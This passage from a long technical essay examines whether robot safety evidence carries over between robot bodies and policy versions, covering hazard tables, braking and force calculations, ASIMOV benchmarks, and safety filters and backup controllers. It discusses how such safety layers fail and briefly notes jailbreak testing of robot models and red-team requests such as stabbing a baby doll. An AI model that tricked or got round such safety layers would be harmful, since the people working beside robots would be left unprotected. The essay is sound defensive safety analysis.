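2. Install one version on every body. If some bodies need fine-tuning, give them all the same amount of data, and treat each result as a separate version.
3. Test every body in every room, with the same lighting, backgrounds and objects, so that the body and the surroundings don't change together.
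4. Leave out one body at a time and predict its success rates from the others. Record the predictions before testing it.
5. Compare the errors with those of simpler methods, such as each task's average across the other bodies, or ten pilot trials on the new one.
6. Repeat everything with the next version, and check whether a loss on one body predicts a loss on the rest.

Testing eight bodies on 20 tasks, with 50 trials of each combination, takes 8,000 trials per version. At four minutes a trial, two versions would take about 1,070 robot-hours, or roughly 130 hours for each robot. That is a lot of robot time for a university laboratory but manageable for a company that already runs a fleet.

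Fifty trials still leave some noise. If the true success rate is 80%, the measured rate would miss it by about 4.5 points on average, so even a perfect prediction would appear slightly wrong. The analysis has to allow for this noise before attributing errors to the change of body. It should also report the largest errors, since predictions that are usually within five points could still miss by 40 on the task a customer bought the robot to do.

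The last step matters most for updates. If a drop in performance on one body reliably appears on the others, a maker could test each new version on a single robot and reject the bad ones without testing them on the rest. Otherwise, version 14 could pass every test on the old packing robot and still be worse at closing flaps with five-fingered hands.

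## Does safety evidence from one robot body count for another?

When the packing robot's maker installs the same version of the policy on the robot with five-fingered hands, the old force readings and dummy-hand trials come from a different machine, so the maker has to gather most of the evidence about physical hazards again. Evidence about the policy's judgement carries over better, though less well than written tests suggest.

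### Eight hazards

In the table, "policy" includes any separate model that plans the robot's steps.

| Hazard | Evidence depends on | Why | What may carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force | Both | The body determines mass, stiffness and padding. The policy chooses speed and posture. | How much force each part of a person can tolerate |
| Pinch points | Mostly the body | Gaps between fingers, joints and covers differ from machine to machine. | The dummy hand and the test procedure |
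| Stopping distance | Mostly the body | Sensing delay, brakes and mass matter most, though the policy chooses speed and load. | The formula, with new measurements |
| Falling | Both | A bolted-down arm can't fall. A walking robot needs sound mechanics and the right commands. | Almost nothing from a fixed robot |
| Dropped loads | Both | The body determines the fingers' shape and friction. The policy chooses the grasp. | The list of awkward objects to test |
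| Sensor blind spots | Mostly the body | Camera positions differ, and the robot's own arms block the view. | Bench tests of the same camera |
| Misunderstood instructions | Mostly the policy | A language model interprets the words, but it may need a clear view of the scene. | Tests with the same weights and wording |
| Unsafe choices in context | Policy, and sometimes the body | General knowledge comes from the weights. Some choices depend on what the robot can lift or hold. | Tests of what burns, cuts or poisons people |

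Contact force shows why an engineer can't simply scale the old readings. A simple model treats the part of the person that the robot hits as a spring. The peak force is then

$$F = v\sqrt{mk}, \qquad m = \frac{m_r m_h}{m_r + m_h}$$

where $v$ is the speed at contact, $k$ is the spring's stiffness, $m_r$ is the moving mass of the robot and $m_h$ is the mass of the body part. Suppose the new arm has a moving mass of 10 kg instead of 5 kg and moves at the old speed. It hits a 40 kg torso with 34% more force. A free hand weighing 0.6 kg feels only 3% more, because the hand moves out of the way. But if the hand is trapped against a box, it can't move, and the force rises by 41%.

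Whether a robot drops a load depends on its fingertips in a similar way. To hold a 2 kg item between two fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with about 20 newtons. With smoother fingertips and a coefficient of 0.3, each has to press with about 33 newtons. A policy that learned to squeeze with 25 newtons, which is enough on the old robot, will drop the item on a new robot with the smoother fingertips.

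Blind spots depend mostly on a robot's body, because sensor placement and the body's geometry determine what the robot can observe, as Gao and colleagues point out. The policy also has some influence, because it can move an arm between the camera and an object.

Some robot bodies can fall and others can't. Gemini Robotics 2 controls the legs of the Apollo 2 humanoid as well as its arms. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* (Reichwein, 2026), an essay by the head of a robot safety firm, notes that an upper-body error drops a cup, while a whole-body error can drop a machine as heavy as an adult on somebody. Thousands of safe hours on a bolted-down pair of arms provide no evidence about the risk of a fall.

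### The same policy with different brakes

Consider two robots that run the same version of a policy and move towards a person at 1 m/s. A robot travels at full speed during its reaction time $t$ and then brakes at a rate $a$, so its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Both robots are moving at 1 m/s. The first reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², so it stops in $0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45$ metres. The second is heavier, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s², so it needs $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$ metres.

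If the safety case requires the robot to begin stopping when a person is 0.6 metres away, the first robot stops with 15 cm to spare, and the second hits the person. No test of the policy's weights could reveal this difference. To stop within 0.6 metres, the second robot would have to slow to about 0.83 m/s, which would change the rhythm of the robot the packers work beside.

These figures assume that the person stands still. The first robot takes 0.7 seconds to stop and the second takes 1.3 seconds. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 1.1 metres while the first robot stops and 2.1 metres while the second does, so the separation has to be about 1.6 metres for the first robot and 2.9 metres for the second.

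The reaction time covers the camera, the computer and any network between them, so it can change even when the arms and brakes stay the same. If moving the policy from the robot to the cloud adds more than 0.15 seconds, the first robot can't stop within 0.6 metres either.

### Tests of judgement

Evidence of decision safety seems to transfer more readily between bodies, because a policy that rejects putting a soft toy on a hot stove should do so whichever arm it controls. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this kind of decision, but they only partly support this argument.

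The original benchmark appeared in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and included questions based on hospital injury reports. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo each scored about 90% on those. Its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, comes from Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* It has three parts:

- Written scenes: 319 scenarios based on American emergency-department records. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. When the question was how a proposed action would change the risk, the top score was only 74%.
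- Video: 287 generated clips of situations turning dangerous. Accuracy in recognising the risk was 40 points lower than in text for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1.
- Constraints: 164 images, each with a limit stated in words, such as a payload of 10 kg per arm. The model points at the objects the robot may handle, and any point on a forbidden object counts as a violation. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, and the top models made the most errors on limits to do with the shape and type of gripper.

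The models did best on general knowledge and worst on questions about a particular robot. Some of that gap must come from the switch from text to images, since scores also fell on the video questions, which didn't involve payloads or grippers. Models that the researchers trained on examples of reasoning through a robot's limits beat all the leading models on the constraint test.

These results still can't show how a robot behaves on a new body, because the models answered questions without moving a robot. Even the video test, which is meant to apply to any body, implicitly assumes a particular one. Models must name the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury, and an answer counts as correct if it is within half a second of the human raters' answer. Suppose the robot has to stop from 1 m/s to prevent the injury. The two robots in the braking example take 0.7 and 1.3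 seconds to do so, so a warning that comes just in time for the faster-stopping robot is 0.6 seconds too late for the other.

### What Google DeepMind tested for Gemini Robotics 2

Gemini Robotics 2 splits the work between models. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that ER 2 watches video, talks to people and plans the steps, then hands the movements to a separate vision-language-action policy. Most of the published safety results concern the planner. The percentages below come from *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a software vendor's article that reproduces the values in Google DeepMind's charts.

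| What was tested | Body | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Planner follows safety instructions about physical limits | Not stated | 97.9%, up from 47.2% for ER 1.6 |
| Planner notices a person within 1 metre | Not stated | 93.0%, up from 51.1% for ER 1.6 |
| Planner halts the robot when a person is near and resumes when the area is clear | A humanoid | Success, with no count of trials |
| ASIMOV-Agentic: planner refuses unsafe commands, judges whether a task is possible and asks for help | Not stated | No score in the launch posts, which refer readers to a separate safety report |
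| On-Device 2 policy: collision rates, quality of movement, unfamiliar conditions | "Specific" bodies, not named | No figures |

The large improvement over ER 1.6 also shows how quickly evidence about judgement can go out of date. In April, Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, called that model the company's safest for robotics so far, but on the July charts it followed safety instructions less than half the time. Results about judgement don't carry over from one version to another, though they may carry over to another body.

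A 93% rate for noticing people means seven misses in every 100 cases. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes an earlier version of this ability, in Gemini Robotics 1.5, as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and says the company hasn't tested its models on every make of robot. The terms in the planner's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbid safety-critical uses such as healthcare, which would probably exclude the invented hospital robot.

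The model card for On-Device 2, the smaller policy that runs on the robot itself, is the most explicit about robot bodies. Google DeepMind ran its safety evaluations on particular robots and mainly tested standing, two-armed manipulation. The card places the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control outside the model's current scope. It therefore gives customers no safety evidence for running the policy on a robot with a wheeled base, even if the arms are the same.

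Google DeepMind's recommended division of work fits the hazard table. A reasoning model handles judgement, low-level controllers handle collisions, balance and force, and hardware-specific safety mechanisms work alongside them. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, similarly calls the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark necessary but insufficient, because testing a model's behaviour doesn't settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

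### From a refusal in text to a safe movement

On-Device 2 outputs movements and no text, so it can't answer an instruction with "no". Refusals have to come from the planner, so they protect people only if every instruction goes through it first. If an engineer connects an app directly to the policy, the planner's 97.9% is no longer evidence about that robot.

A robot can act unsafely even if its planner refuses unsafe instructions. Suppose someone asks the robot to put away a can of lighter fluid. The planner approves "put the can on the counter", and a reviewer who reads only that text would find nothing wrong. The policy then sets the can on the hob because it is the nearest flat surface.

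A policy can also learn a movement without learning when to withhold it. Its training data usually shows people doing reasonable things, such as placing pans on a stove. From this it can learn how to place an object on a stove, but not that a soft toy doesn't belong there. The vision-language model may supply that knowledge, but only a test with real movements can show whether the policy uses it.

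The format of an answer can affect a model's safety results even without a robot. In April tests, Graesser and Xu compared models on safety instructions using three answer formats. ER 1.6 and the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash were both highly accurate in text, but ER 1.6 was better at pointing to objects and Gemini 3.0 Flash was better at drawing boxes around them. Switching from points to boxes reversed the models' order, so switching from text to arm movements could plausibly do so too.

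A planner's performance also depends on what carries out the plan. According to Utomo's figures, ER 2 scored 74.0% when it directed a person operating a robot remotely, 60.0% when it directed a real robot policy and 42.9% with a simulated one. These scores measure how well the planner directs a task and don't directly measure harm, but they show that a planner's result with one operator or policy doesn't predict its result with another.

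*Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six leading language models as a robot's controller, giving them four unsafe instructions involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick. Four of the six refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. This is an easy test, and a safety case would need far more than refusal in most trials.

Robocurve, a group that tests robots, found evidence that a robot's judgement depends on its cameras. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that robots crossed the accepted risk threshold in 27% of the group's tests, which included a request to stab a baby doll lying beside a baguette. The figure rose to 88% when the researchers deliberately blurred the camera images. An ordinary change of camera is much milder than that, but a robot has to recognise the doll to refuse to stab it, so evidence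 of good judgement should specify the cameras as well as the weights.

Newer benchmarks test more but don't close this gap. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgement are inadequate, and add 540 tasks that unfold over time to 1,092 based on single scenes. In November Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether a robot's model keeps to its safety rules when someone tries to make it break them. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon. That result should hold across bodies that use the model in the same way, because the attack is aimed at the model. But it doesn't cover cases in which an honest user makes a reasonable request and the robot carries it out dangerously.

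### Starting again or reusing the parts

Reichwein takes the strictest position, writing that when a policy moves to a new body, "the safety case does not move at all". He argues that in fields such as nuclear power and aerospace, a safety case applies to one configuration of motors, sensors, operating limits and installed layout. A new hand changes the forces, which changes the pinch-point analysis, then the guarding, and then the emergency-stop timing. Google DeepMind therefore created three sets of hazards to analyse when it ran one version of a policy on Apollo 2 with two kinds of hand and on a pair of fixed arms.

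He has a commercial interest in this view, since his firm sells expertise in the area, but the chain of effects is real. It is easy to miss because the engineer responsible for each step may see it as a small change. He says he would weaken his claim if a standard for walking robots included a workable check triggered by a change of body, or if a major installer published a year of incident data showing that harm stayed limited across such changes.

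The opposing view is that robots that share parts can also share the safety evidence about those parts. If both robots use the same camera, the camera's bench tests apply to both. If both use the same planner with the same instructions, fitting a new hand doesn't change its answers to written questions. The hazard list, the dummy hand and the collection of dangerous instructions can also be reused, and may have taken months to produce.

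Both positions can be right, because they concern different levels of the safety case. The top claim, that this robot is acceptably safe at this station, always needs a new argument. Lower-level evidence can still apply if the engineer can name everything it depends on and show that none of it changed. A grip-force test, for example, might depend on the motor, its controller, the fingertips and the temperature. If the new robot differs only in arm length, the test result probably still applies.

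Reuse works best for tests of a part on its own. The maker still has to test the assembled robot, because its parts may interact differently when the same camera sits behind a different arm or the same planner directs a faster policy. The maker of the five-fingered packing robot, for example, could keep the camera's bench tests and the planner's written tests, but it would need new force readings, pinch tests and stopping distances, as well as trials of whether the robot acts on the planner's refusals.

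### Waymo's change of vehicle

Waymo is a practical case of partial reuse. Its fifth-generation system drives Jaguar I-PACE cars. The sixth generation went into driverless service on a different vehicle, the Ojai, and Waymo also intends it for the Hyundai IONIQ 5. The sensors changed too. Waymo says the new system has fewer than half as many cameras, with higher resolution, and redesigned lidar (laser scanners) and radar.

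In an earlier announcement, Waymo said that knowledge from previous hardware generations "drastically reduces the miles needed to train and validate" the models that drive the cars. Reusing that knowledge for training is uncontroversial, because the new car's tests can expose whatever didn't carry over. The claim that it also reduces the miles needed for validation is much stronger, because the old miles then replace some of those tests.

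Waymo also retested extensively, from single components of the new hardware up to the whole system, on closed courses, in simulation and on public roads. By the time of the earlier announcement, the new sensors had covered thousands of real miles and millions of simulated ones. When driverless operation began, the passengers were employees and their guests, with the public to follow.

The announcements don't reveal how many test miles the old record replaced, which safety claims for the Ojai depend on evidence from the Jaguar, or how the Ojai performed in its tests. There is no public safety case for the new vehicle that answers these questions.

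Under the rule of three, 10,000 miles without a serious crash supports a claim of fewer than one per 3,300 miles, which is useless for a taxi service. Waymo's earlier vehicles supplied most of the nearly 200 million driverless miles it cites. Even if the Ojai covered far more test miles than that 10,000 before its launch, confidence that its serious crashes would be rare probably came largely from the earlier vehicles and from simulation.

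Whether that is reasonable depends on how the software is built. It might convert the readings from either set of sensors into the same kind of list of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Tests of the part that decides how to drive from that list could then carry over, as long as the new sensors lead to similar errors in the list. If the new cameras miss cyclists at dusk more often, the old tests of how the car behaves around cyclists are weaker evidence. Evidence about braking distance has to come from the Ojai itself.

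Robot makers probably can't reuse as much safety evidence as Waymo did when it changed vehicles. Both of Waymo's vehicles have four wheels and drive on the same roads under the same laws, and the company had a very large driving record before the change. Replacing a robot's two-finger gripper with a five-fingered hand changes how it makes contact with every object it handles.

### One fault on every body

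Shared weights can also carry a fault to every body that runs them. If version 13 of the packing policy misreads a supplier's new hazard label, the old robot and the five-fingered one will probably both misread it. Waymo's description doesn't tie its school-bus fault to a particular camera or car, so the same software could well have behaved the same way on another vehicle.

Bad results therefore carry over to another body better than good ones do. If the old robot hands someone a knife blade-first, the maker has good reason to stop the release on every body until it finds the cause. The cause may be specific to the old robot's body, such as a gripper that can hold the knife only by its handle. But even if the old robot hands over the knife correctly in 1,000 trials, the new one could still fail because of its own hand, camera or reach.

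Robots that share faults are also less able to catch each other's mistakes. Hansen and Xu describe different robots that communicate and hand work to each other. Suppose one packing robot fills a box and a second checks the label, and each misreads one label in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both misread the same label about once in a million boxes. If they run the same weights and fail on the same labels, both misread it once in 1,000 boxes, and the second robot's check adds nothing. A different model, a barcode scanner or a person would be a better check.

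The maker can correct a shared fault once and send the new version to every robot, but doing so updates the policy on all the bodies at the same time. Version 14 may read the label correctly but also move a little faster, which could be harmless on the robot that stops in 0.45 metres and dangerous on the one that needs 0.8.

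## Can a separate safety layer make policy updates harmless?

A safety layer is a separate mechanism that limits or stops the robot whatever the policy commands. If one held the packing robot to a safe speed near people, it wouldn't matter to the packers that version 14 of the policy commanded faster movements. A safety layer can preserve some claims about speed and distance through repeated updates, as long as the body stays the same, but it does much less to preserve claims about judgement.

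The argument for a safety layer runs like this:

1. Every command passes through the layer on its way to the motors, and nothing can bypass it.
2. Engineers show that the layer keeps the robot within a stated limit for any command at all.
3. A policy can affect the robot only by sending commands.
4. The limit therefore holds for every version, including versions that nobody has trained yet.

When a separate safety layer enforces a limit, the evidence that the limit holds doesn't refer to a version of the policy, so replacing the policy doesn't void it. Bajcsy's lecture slides, *Updating Safety Online*, present the limit as a boundary within which any planner may run, with a safety controller taking over at the edge. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about contracts, which are written statements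 of what a component needs and what it guarantees. If an updated component still meets its contracts, engineers may not have to verify the whole system again. But showing that a learned policy meets a contract is the hard part, and a safety layer avoids this by enforcing the limit from outside the policy.

### Fixed limits and backup controllers

The simplest layer is a set of fixed limits on speed, force and separation. A safety-rated controller, designed so that its own faults stop the robot, monitors joint speeds and motor torques and cuts the power if either exceeds its limit. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and the controller slows or stops the robot as that distance shrinks. A force limit can end a squeeze but reacts too late to soften the first instant of an impact, so the robot also needs a speed limit.

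*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) adapts this idea to learned policies with a filter that keeps the robot on the path the policy has planned and slows it down when necessary. The robot then stays in situations that resemble its training. But Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intervention-Robust VLA* that braking can't take the robot around an obstacle that blocks the path.

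The Simplex design adds a second controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while the system runs, which is very close to the problem here. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, here the learned policy, which needs no guarantee
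- a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, which might draw the arms in slowly and hold them still
- a decision module that monitors the robot and switches to the backup before the policy can take it somewhere the backup can't recover from.

The decision module must allow for the worst command the policy could send. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the arm can accelerate at 5 m/s², the arm can gain 0.5 m/s between checks, and the backup must still be able to stop it. Zheng and colleagues note that engineers often have to set switching thresholds by testing, which gives no formal guarantee. A threshold chosen from version 12's usual behaviour would need retesting with version 13.

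*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes how this design limits the robot. The policy can operate only in situations from which engineers have certified that the backup can recover, so a cautious certificate leaves few situations in which the robot can work. Filters avoid the abrupt handover to the backup, but they can "chatter", making rapid corrections back and forth.

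### The filter condition

A filter changes each unsafe command as little as possible. It depends on a safety function $h(x)$, where $x$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, including positions and speeds. The function is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter accepts a command $a$ only if

$$\dot h(x,a) + \alpha\,h(x) \ge 0$$

Here $\dot h(x,a)$ is the rate at which $h$ would change if the robot carried out the command, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. (Papers often replace $\alpha h$ with a more general increasing function of $h$.) If the policy's command fails the test, the filter sends the closest command that passes:

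$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{\tilde a}\ \|\tilde a - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,\tilde a) + \alpha\,h(x) \ge 0$$

The margin can then shrink no faster than $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero but never reaches it, so a robot that starts on the safe side stays there. Engineers call $h$ a control barrier function.

Suppose the packing robot's hand has to stay at least 0.5 metres from a packer. If $d$ is the distance between them, then $h = d - 0.5$. The command is the speed $u$ towards the packer. When the packer stands still, the distance shrinks at speed $u$, so $\dot h = -u$ and the condition becomes

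$$u \le \alpha\,(d - 0.5)$$

With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the hand may approach at up to 1 m/s from 1 metre away, at up to 0.5 m/s from 0.75 metres, and not at all from 0.5 metres. If version 12 commands 0.8 m/s at 0.75 metres and version 13 commands 1.2 m/s, the filter sends 0.5 m/s to the motors in both cases.

If the packer walks towards the hand at 1.6 m/s, the limit becomes $u \le 2(d - 0.5) - 1.6$. The robot may stay still only if the packer is at least 1.3 metres away. At one metre it has to back away at 0.6 m/s, and at 0.5 metres it has to back away as fast as the packer walks. An arm bolted to a bench soon runs out of room, and no filter can stop a person from walking into it. The safety case therefore also needs a claim about what happens when someone touches the robot.

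### What the guarantee depends on

The proof applies to a real robot only if the robot behaves as the equations assume. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that covers the whole arm and anything it holds. In tests with the π0.5 policy, over 1,600 simulated episodes in scenes full of obstacles, the filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 23.1% to 91.2%. There should have been no collisions if the assumptions had always held, but some obstacles were never in view, some held objects slipped in the gripper, and some contacts stopped the arm from following its commands accurately.

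A filter can't keep the robot away from a person it hasn't detected. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their filter on a real Franka arm, using two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, while a person repeatedly reached into its workspace. The margin stayed positive throughout the trial they describe, but they give no hardware statistics. Their guarantee requires a map that errs toward making obstacles too large. Fast movement makes this requirement harder to meet, because the map lags behind the person.

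Small position errors can make a safety filter much less effective in close work. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested a filter that simulates several of the policy's proposed movements and picks the safest. A typical error of 3.18 mm in object positions removed 70% of the safety gain on one set of simulated tasks and 34% on another. The test counted pushing the wrong object by more than 5 mm as unsafe, so errors this small would probably matter less when a robot is keeping half a metre away from a person.

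A safety filter needs a correct model of the robot's body, including anything the robot is holding. When Wilkinson and colleagues' filter ignored held objects, the share of collision-free episodes fell from 91.2% to 76.7%. A new policy can therefore undermine the filter even when the robot hasn't changed, because it may carry objects differently. The hospital robot's version 8 carries two cartons at arm's length, and a filter that engineers tested with one carton held close to the body may not protect the second.

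The filter can enforce its limit only if the robot has enough braking. The packing example assumes the motors can change speed instantly. At one metre the filter permits 1 m/s, which leaves half a metre to the limit. The robot that needs 0.45 metres to stop from that speed can stay outside the limit, but the one that needs 0.8 metres would end up 30 cm inside it.

The filter needs at least one acceptable command. In Bolla's tests on one set of tasks, when the policy's first choice was unsafe, 43% of decisions had no safe option among 64 proposed movements. The filter then tried lifting the arm, a movement that didn't come from the policy.

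### A new policy or a new body

When these conditions hold, a limit on speed or distance should remain valid after most policy updates on the same body. The maker still has to check that the new version doesn't change what the robot carries, where it works or what its sensors can detect.

A new body differs from a policy update because the layer's model includes mass, shape, delay and braking. Bajcsy's slides list changes in a robot's dynamics and in its control over its movements among the reasons to adapt both the safe region and the safety controller. The equation can stay the same, but engineers have to derive its numbers again and then test whether the new machine matches them.

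Deriving the numbers may become fairly easy. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, built a safeguard that uses a standard description file of the robot and a physics simulator:

1. It samples about a thousand joint positions near the current one.
2. The simulator checks which of them would cause a collision.
3. The safeguard builds a region that is very probably almost free of collisions.
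4. It shortens any movement that would leave the region.

The team used the method on two makes of arm, with two learned policies and a human operator. It needed no new training for either arm, and most settings stayed the same. One setting, the largest step per joint, was based on the size of the commands, so a new policy version that makes larger movements might need a different value.

The human operator deliberately tried to steer a real arm into obstacles, and the safeguard kept pulling it away. The published account gives no count of attempts, but this is a good way to test a safety layer because the result doesn't depend on any version of a policy.

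The table covers experiments that used one safeguard or one method with several policies or bodies. It includes *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), which trains a neural network to act as the filter on several two-armed robots.

| Experiment | What varied | Setting | Result with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaudin and colleagues, xArm7 | Same method as on the Franka, different arm and policy | Hardware, 25 runs per condition | Runs with a collision fell from 100% to 0%. Task success fell from 52% to 44%. |
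| Beaudin and colleagues, Franka | Same method as on the xArm7, different arm and policy | Simulation, 200 episodes | Time steps in collision fell from 31.3% to 0.04% at most. Task success fell from 73.3% to 66.4%. |
| Huang and colleagues | Two policies, one arm | Hardware | Up to 90% of runs were both safe and successful, compared with 0% for ordinary policies. |
| Bolla | Three policies | Simulation | The share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 23.5 points on the main tasks. |
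| Tabbara and colleagues | Five bodies | Simulation | Episodes with a collision fell from 64.1% to 39.8% on bodies used in training and 49.8% on new ones. |

The xArm7 result is the most relevant to a safety case because it comes from a real robot whose policy had never trained with the obstacle. But 25 runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to about 11%. The safeguard also assumes that obstacles stay still while the robot moves. Beaudin and colleagues leave moving people to future work, so the safeguard would not yet protect the packers.

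Bolla's filter raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94.0% for π0.5 on one set of tasks, but only from 40.4% to 63.4% in one test of another policy, π0-FAST. Apart from its two emergency movements, the filter can choose only among the policy's own proposals, so a safety rate measured with one policy is weak evidence of how safe the next will be. A filter that computes its own safe command depends less on the policy.

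### Physical limits don't supply judgement

None of these filters can determine whether the robot should do the task at all, so it could still put the soft toy on the hot stove.

Even a purely physical filter has to take some account of context, because a robot that avoids every object can't pick anything up. On Wilkinson and colleagues' real arm, the software identified the target from the task description and removed it from the obstacle map. If the software chose the wrong object, the filter would stop protecting that object.

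In a position paper, Kim and colleagues propose two gates. A decision gate after the planner would reject unsuitable plans or ask the user what they meant, and an action gate before the motors would enforce the physical limits. Both must be impossible to bypass, and engineers should be able to test and replace each part without retraining the policy. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) also call for layers that take account of context, because people can trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe acts.

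The decision gate is much harder to verify than a speed limit. It may itself use a language model, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies can share training data and so make the same mistakes. They give worked examples but no experiments, so although their architecture is a reasonable plan, there is little evidence yet that it works as a whole.

### When stopping isn't safe

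Kim and colleagues give the example of a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot, leaving it beside the child with the pan in its hand. They would instead have the gates work together, so that the robot would keep one metre from the child rather than the usual 0.3, slow down and put the pan somewhere farther away. If the action gate couldn't maintain that distance, the decision gate would reject the plan or ask a person.

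Stopping can also keep a robot from finishing its task. Beaudin and colleagues' safeguard normally moves the arm away from obstacles when it can't find a region that passes its test. When they replaced this movement with a plain stop in simulation, task success fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

A walking robot can fall if it freezes in mid-stride, so its safety layer has to keep it moving. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that can change where a four-legged robot puts its feet. The filter simulates the next five footsteps and looks for safer ones if it predicts a collision. This substantially reduced violations in simulation and on a real robot but didn't eliminate them.

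That filter depends on the learned walking policy below it. The policy has to carry out the corrected steps, and the filter uses it in its predictions. If the maker retrains the policy, they also need to recheck the evidence about the filter.

A humanoid may sometimes have no safe movement left. *FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter that looks for the movement with the lowest predicted peak harm in this case. The team ran it on a Unitree G1 humanoid but didn't measure safety or harm on the hardware, and the method has no formal guarantee. A safety case for a walking robot can't yet rely on anything as simple as a robot arm's emergency stop.

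### A layer that has to act more often

Suppose the hospital robot's safety layer fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. Version 7 of the policy triggers it ten times a day, so the layer should fail about once in 1,000 days. If version 8 triggers it 500 times a day, the layer should fail every 20 days. Nothing about the layer has changed, but people are exposed to its failures 50 times as often:

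$$\text{failures per day} = \text{interventions per day} \times \text{probability of failure per intervention}$$

The proof of the safety layer's limit still holds after a policy update, but a claim about how often someone will be hurt doesn't, because that rate depends partly on the policy.

Safeguards can intervene often. On the simulated Franka arm, Beaudin and colleagues' safeguard intervened in 54.2% of time steps, compared with 22.5% for an older safeguard. Many of these interventions only slowed the arm near an obstacle, so the rate is not a count of near misses. On the real xArm7, the safeguard intervened in 71.2% of time steps even in successful runs, and the average successful run took 97 seconds instead of 54. Some runs failed because the policy repeatedly pushed the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback pushed it back.

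Huang and colleagues explain that frequent corrections cause trouble because each one moves the robot toward situations unlike those in its training data, where the policy is less reliable and its next command may be worse. To reduce this problem, they record the same number of demonstrations but vary the routes used to complete the task. Policies trained this way worked better with the filter than policies trained on repeated demonstrations of the usual route. This comparison is close to a test of an update, since the training data changed while the kind of filter stayed the same. It shows that retraining can greatly change how well a policy works with its safety layer.

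### Guardrails that are themselves learned

A learned guardrail can depend on the policy as much as the monitor tuned to version 7 did. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) reports an example from a transport task. The policy alone kept 57.8% of runs safe, but adding a filter trained in advance and then left fixed cut this to 18.2%. When the filter kept adapting to the current policy, 80.2% of runs were safe. However, such a filter needs new tests as it changes, just as a monitor that keeps learning does.

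To work well, the learned filter in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) needed data from the policy it guarded. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) trains a filter on top of one frozen policy to keep the hand from dropping objects. Training takes about four hours, which is short enough to repeat after every policy update, but each repeat produces a new filter that needs its own tests.

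A network that predicts danger can score well overall but still be poor at comparing possible movements. Bolla trained networks to predict whether a movement would be unsafe. They scored up to 0.864 at recognising dangerous situations, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.551 to 0.560 at ranking 16 possible movements from the same situation. They had mostly learned to recognise when the robot was in a dangerous place, which is of little help in choosing what to do next.

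Moving a learned filter to a new body can also increase collisions. Tabbara and colleagues trained their filter on four robots and tested it on a fifth, repeating this for each of the five. The filter reduced collisions on four of the five, but on the Piper arms, collisions rose from 51.6% of episodes without the filter to 56.0% with it. When the training data included the Piper, the collision rate with the filter fell to 29.3%.

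### The case for training safety into the policy

Some researchers would rather train the policy itself to behave safely. They can point to language models, where further training on human feedback or written principles has greatly reduced harmful answers. A policy trained this way could use context that a distance filter lacks, and a safety layer wouldn't have to keep overriding it.

*SAFTER* (2026) trained a navigation policy with a safety filter in place, then tested it on maps like those in training. With the filter switched off, the policy succeeded in 95.1% of runs, so it had evidently learned much of what the filter enforced. With the filter on, it succeeded in 99.7%, so the failure rate was still about 16 times higher without the filter.

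Kim and colleagues object that a trained model has no barrier between a bad decision and the motors. Catastrophic failures, the most important cases, are also rare in training data, so the policy learns least about them. Huang and colleagues add that safety training works only to the extent that its scenarios match the real site.

Another objection to relying on trained-in safety is that a maker who changes a robot's policy every month has to gather the evidence again for every version. Training for safety is still worthwhile, because a policy that rarely triggers the safety layer is more useful and less exposed to the layer's failures. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies trained with the same filter they would use in service learned to avoid unnecessary overrides, but replacing either the policy or the filter could remove that benefit.

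## What do laws and standards require when a robot's software changes?

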